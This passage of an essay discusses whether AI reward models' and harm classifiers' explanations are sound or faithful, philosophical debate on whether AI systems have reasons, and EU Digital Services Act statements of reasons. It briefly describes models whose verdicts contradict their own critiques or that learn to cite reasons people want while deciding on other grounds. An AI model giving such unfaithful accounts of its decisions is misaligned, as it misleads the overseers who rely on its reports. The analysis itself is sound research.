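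Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for the model's choice by a score for how well its reasons matched a person's, so a correct choice with no matching reasons got no reward. The score was higher if the matching reasons came early in the model's list. For example, if a person gave three reasons and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. If the model's second and third reasons match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/3, or 0.39.

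In the same experiment, training on choices alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, even though it made the choices more accurate. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to almost zero and rationale consistency rose to 0.37. On creative writing, which the training data didn't cover, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

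The combined reward also improved the choices. The larger of two reward models reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, compared with 75.7% when trained on choices alone. A language model trained with that reward model also scored higher on creative writing (69% against 62%). On hard general prompts, the difference (21% against 19%) was within the margin of error.

### Sound critiques and faithful ones

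Both papers test whether critiques are sound, meaning that they give good reasons for the choice. A critique is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the choice. Suppose a reward model prefers answer A to the refusal only because A is longer, but its critique cites A's emergency advice. The critique is sound, because the advice is a good reason to prefer A, but it is not faithful. A critique that cited A's length would be faithful but unsound.

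A critique written after the verdict is the least likely to be faithful. If someone asks Llama Guard why it generated "unsafe", the network runs again and produces a plausible continuation of the text. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such replies aren't really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect how the model produced its output.

Generative reward models write the critique first, so it can affect the verdict. But the network also has both responses in its input and could favour one before it writes the critique. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that when they rewarded only the critique, the model gave verdicts that contradicted it, so a good critique doesn't guarantee a verdict that follows from it. The gains from rewarding both suggest that better critiques led to better verdicts, but training could also have improved the two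 separately.

A researcher could test this more directly by replacing the critique with one that favours the other response and checking whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the critique had little influence. If it does, the critique could still be incomplete, because length might have led the model to look for faults only in the shorter answer. The researcher could check for this by padding the shorter answer with redundant phrases. If the verdict switched and the critiques written before and after the padding didn't mention length, they would be omitting part of the cause.

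Rewarding critiques for resembling human ones doesn't necessarily make them more faithful, because a model could learn to write the reasons people want to read while its choices still depend on something else.

### Whether a system can have reasons at all

A faithful critique would reveal what influenced the verdict, but an influence isn't necessarily a motivating reason. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, names Zerilli and Baum and colleagues as defenders of the view that explanation methods can show a system's reasons. Their arguments differ in places, but the combined case is roughly this:

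1. People explain their decisions by citing a few reasons, and others usually accept this as enough to judge whether a decision was justified.
2. Human minds are about as opaque as neural networks, so explanations of a network's outputs needn't meet a higher standard.
3. Something is a system's reason if it plays the same part in producing the output as a reason plays in producing a person's decision.
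4. Explanation methods can identify such things accurately enough to predict what the system will do.
5. So these explanations can give a system's reasons.

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli applies this to a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" might include a rule that offenders over 21 with an offence rated above 8 out of 10 are high risk. If that were its only belief, anyone could predict that it would classify an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 as low risk.

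Zerilli treats the rule as playing the part of a belief, without claiming that the network literally believes anything. Knowing the rule lets people challenge the decision. If a tool linked a prisoner's Hispanic heritage with criminality, that link would be grounds to object. For a harm classifier, the corresponding belief might be "a text that states a dangerous dose breaks the self-harm rule". A reviewer who knew this could predict that the classifier would also flag a hospital's dosing chart, and conclude that the company should change the classifier.

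Baum and colleagues base their argument on responsibility. If a reviewer reads answer A and thinks it is fine, but the classifier flags it, she can't tell whether the classifier has detected something she missed or made a mistake. On their view, any decision she makes is therefore arbitrary, and it would be hard to hold her responsible for it. This seems too strong, because she could compare the classifier's error rate with her own, although she still wouldn't know what to recheck in this answer.

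They argue that reasons would, because two parties can disagree about the facts or about how to weigh them. If the classifier's score depends on mistaking "mg" for "g", the disagreement is about the facts, and the reviewer can ignore the flag. If the classifier scores any dose as harmful, even next to emergency advice, the disagreement is about how to weigh the dose, and she has to consider whether the advice makes enough difference.

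Baum and colleagues find contrastive examples less useful for this purpose. Suppose that deleting the emergency advice would raise answer A's harm score from 0.62 to 0.80. The advice might lower the score of any text, or it might only offset the effect of the dose. One contrast isn't enough to tell which. If deleting similar advice from an answer with no dose didn't change that answer's score, the advice would probably matter only in combination with a dose.

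Graff rejects the claim that something is a reason if it plays the right part in producing an output. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about what it means to explain a person's action by their reasons, and Graff argues that explainable AI fits neither.

On causal and dispositional theories, the explanation identifies states of the person that led to the action or disposed them to do it. But a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, which here means taking something to count for or against an action. Graff finds it unclear how states of a black-box model could be such an attitude. The number of grams in answer A may raise the score, but so might a typing error, and nothing in the arithmetic marks one of them as counting against the answer.

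According to interpretative theories, an explanation shows what was good about a decision from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to answer further questions accurately. For example, a moderator asked why a stated dose matters could reply that she is worried about someone taking an overdose. This kind of explanation requires a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, and Graff argues that black-box models and the methods designed to explain them don't meet that condition.

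Graff's objection seems right for a classifier that outputs only a score. Once we know that the number of grams added 0.30, there is no further question about what concern lay behind the score. A generative reward model is a harder case because it can produce an answer to that question, which may be sensible. But the answer would also have to be accurate about the model that gave the verdict, so it again matters whether the model's critiques are faithful.

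Zerilli could reply that none of this matters for judging a decision, as long as the explanation predicts the system's behaviour. That is a good reply if the purpose is to find bad patterns, such as the link between heritage and risk. But an explanation can predict scores without identifying what affects them. The explanations "it flags dangerous doses" and "it flags numbers followed by a unit of weight" might predict the same scores on almost every medical text. Testing the classifier on a cake recipe would distinguish them, but somebody would have to think of that test. Graff also warns that calling the results "reasons" may give users false expectations and lead them to rely on a system too much.

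Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the comparison between human minds and neural networks. There is good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In a study by Johansson and others, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Defenders of the comparison conclude that human explanations are no more reliable than an AI system's.

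Peters replies that stating a reason often changes what people do next. If a moderator says she blocked an answer because it gave a dose without emergency advice, she will feel some pressure to allow the next answer if it includes the advice, and colleagues can hold her to what she said. Even if her reason described her first decision poorly, it becomes a better guide to later ones. A system that explains a classifier's scores has no such effect, because it doesn't change the classifier.

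This argument is limited, as Peters acknowledges, because it shows only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a network's, not that they always are or that people are more accurate. A tired moderator might forget her stated reason by the afternoon, while a classifier with fixed weights treats identical texts identically. Peters has still found an important difference, since nobody would think a generative reward model had broken a commitment by praising emergency advice in one critique and ignoring it in the next.

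The company can make commitments on the system's behalf. If it publishes a rubric and corrects decisions that depart from the rubric, users can predict later decisions and complain about inconsistent ones. The reasons would then belong to the company. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons (reasons that others can examine) for the outputs of opaque systems. Explanations can do this even if the system didn't treat anything as a reason.

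### The statement of reasons in EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes companies responsible for giving reasons in this way. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts a user's post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must usually send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The duty covers removing or demoting a post and suspending an account.

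The Article probably doesn't apply when a company blocks its own assistant's answer before anyone sees it, since the user didn't provide that text. But suppose the user copies answer A to a health forum, whose classifier gives the post 0.62, and the forum removes everything above 0.5. The forum's statement must then include at least:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
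- the facts and circumstances the forum relied on
- any use of automated means in reaching the decision
- the law or term that the post allegedly breaks, and why the forum thinks the post breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

Telling a user "Your post scored 0.62 and our threshold is 0.5" would help describe the automated means, but wouldn't explain why the post breaks any particular term. Adding a category such as "self-harm" would point the user to the relevant term, but not to what in the post breaks it. A score could therefore be part of a statement of reasons, but almost certainly not all of it.

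Article 17 requires the forum to explain why the post breaks the term, which is a justification, and to give the facts it relied on, which are closer to a motivating reason. If a moderator read the post and decided to remove it, her reasons can serve as both. If the forum removed the post automatically, it relied on the score. A language model could write a sound explanation afterwards, such as that the post states a dangerous dose, but the number of grams may have had little effect on the score. Article 17 doesn't specify whether the explanation has to match the classifier's internal computation, but a forum that presented the language model's explanation as the basis for its decision would misdescribe what it relied on.

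The statement must also be precise enough for the user to effectively exercise the right to challenge the decision. A score of 0.62 alone gives the user nothing to dispute. But if the forum says it removed the post for stating a dangerous dose without explaining how to get help, the user can point to the paragraph with the emergency advice.
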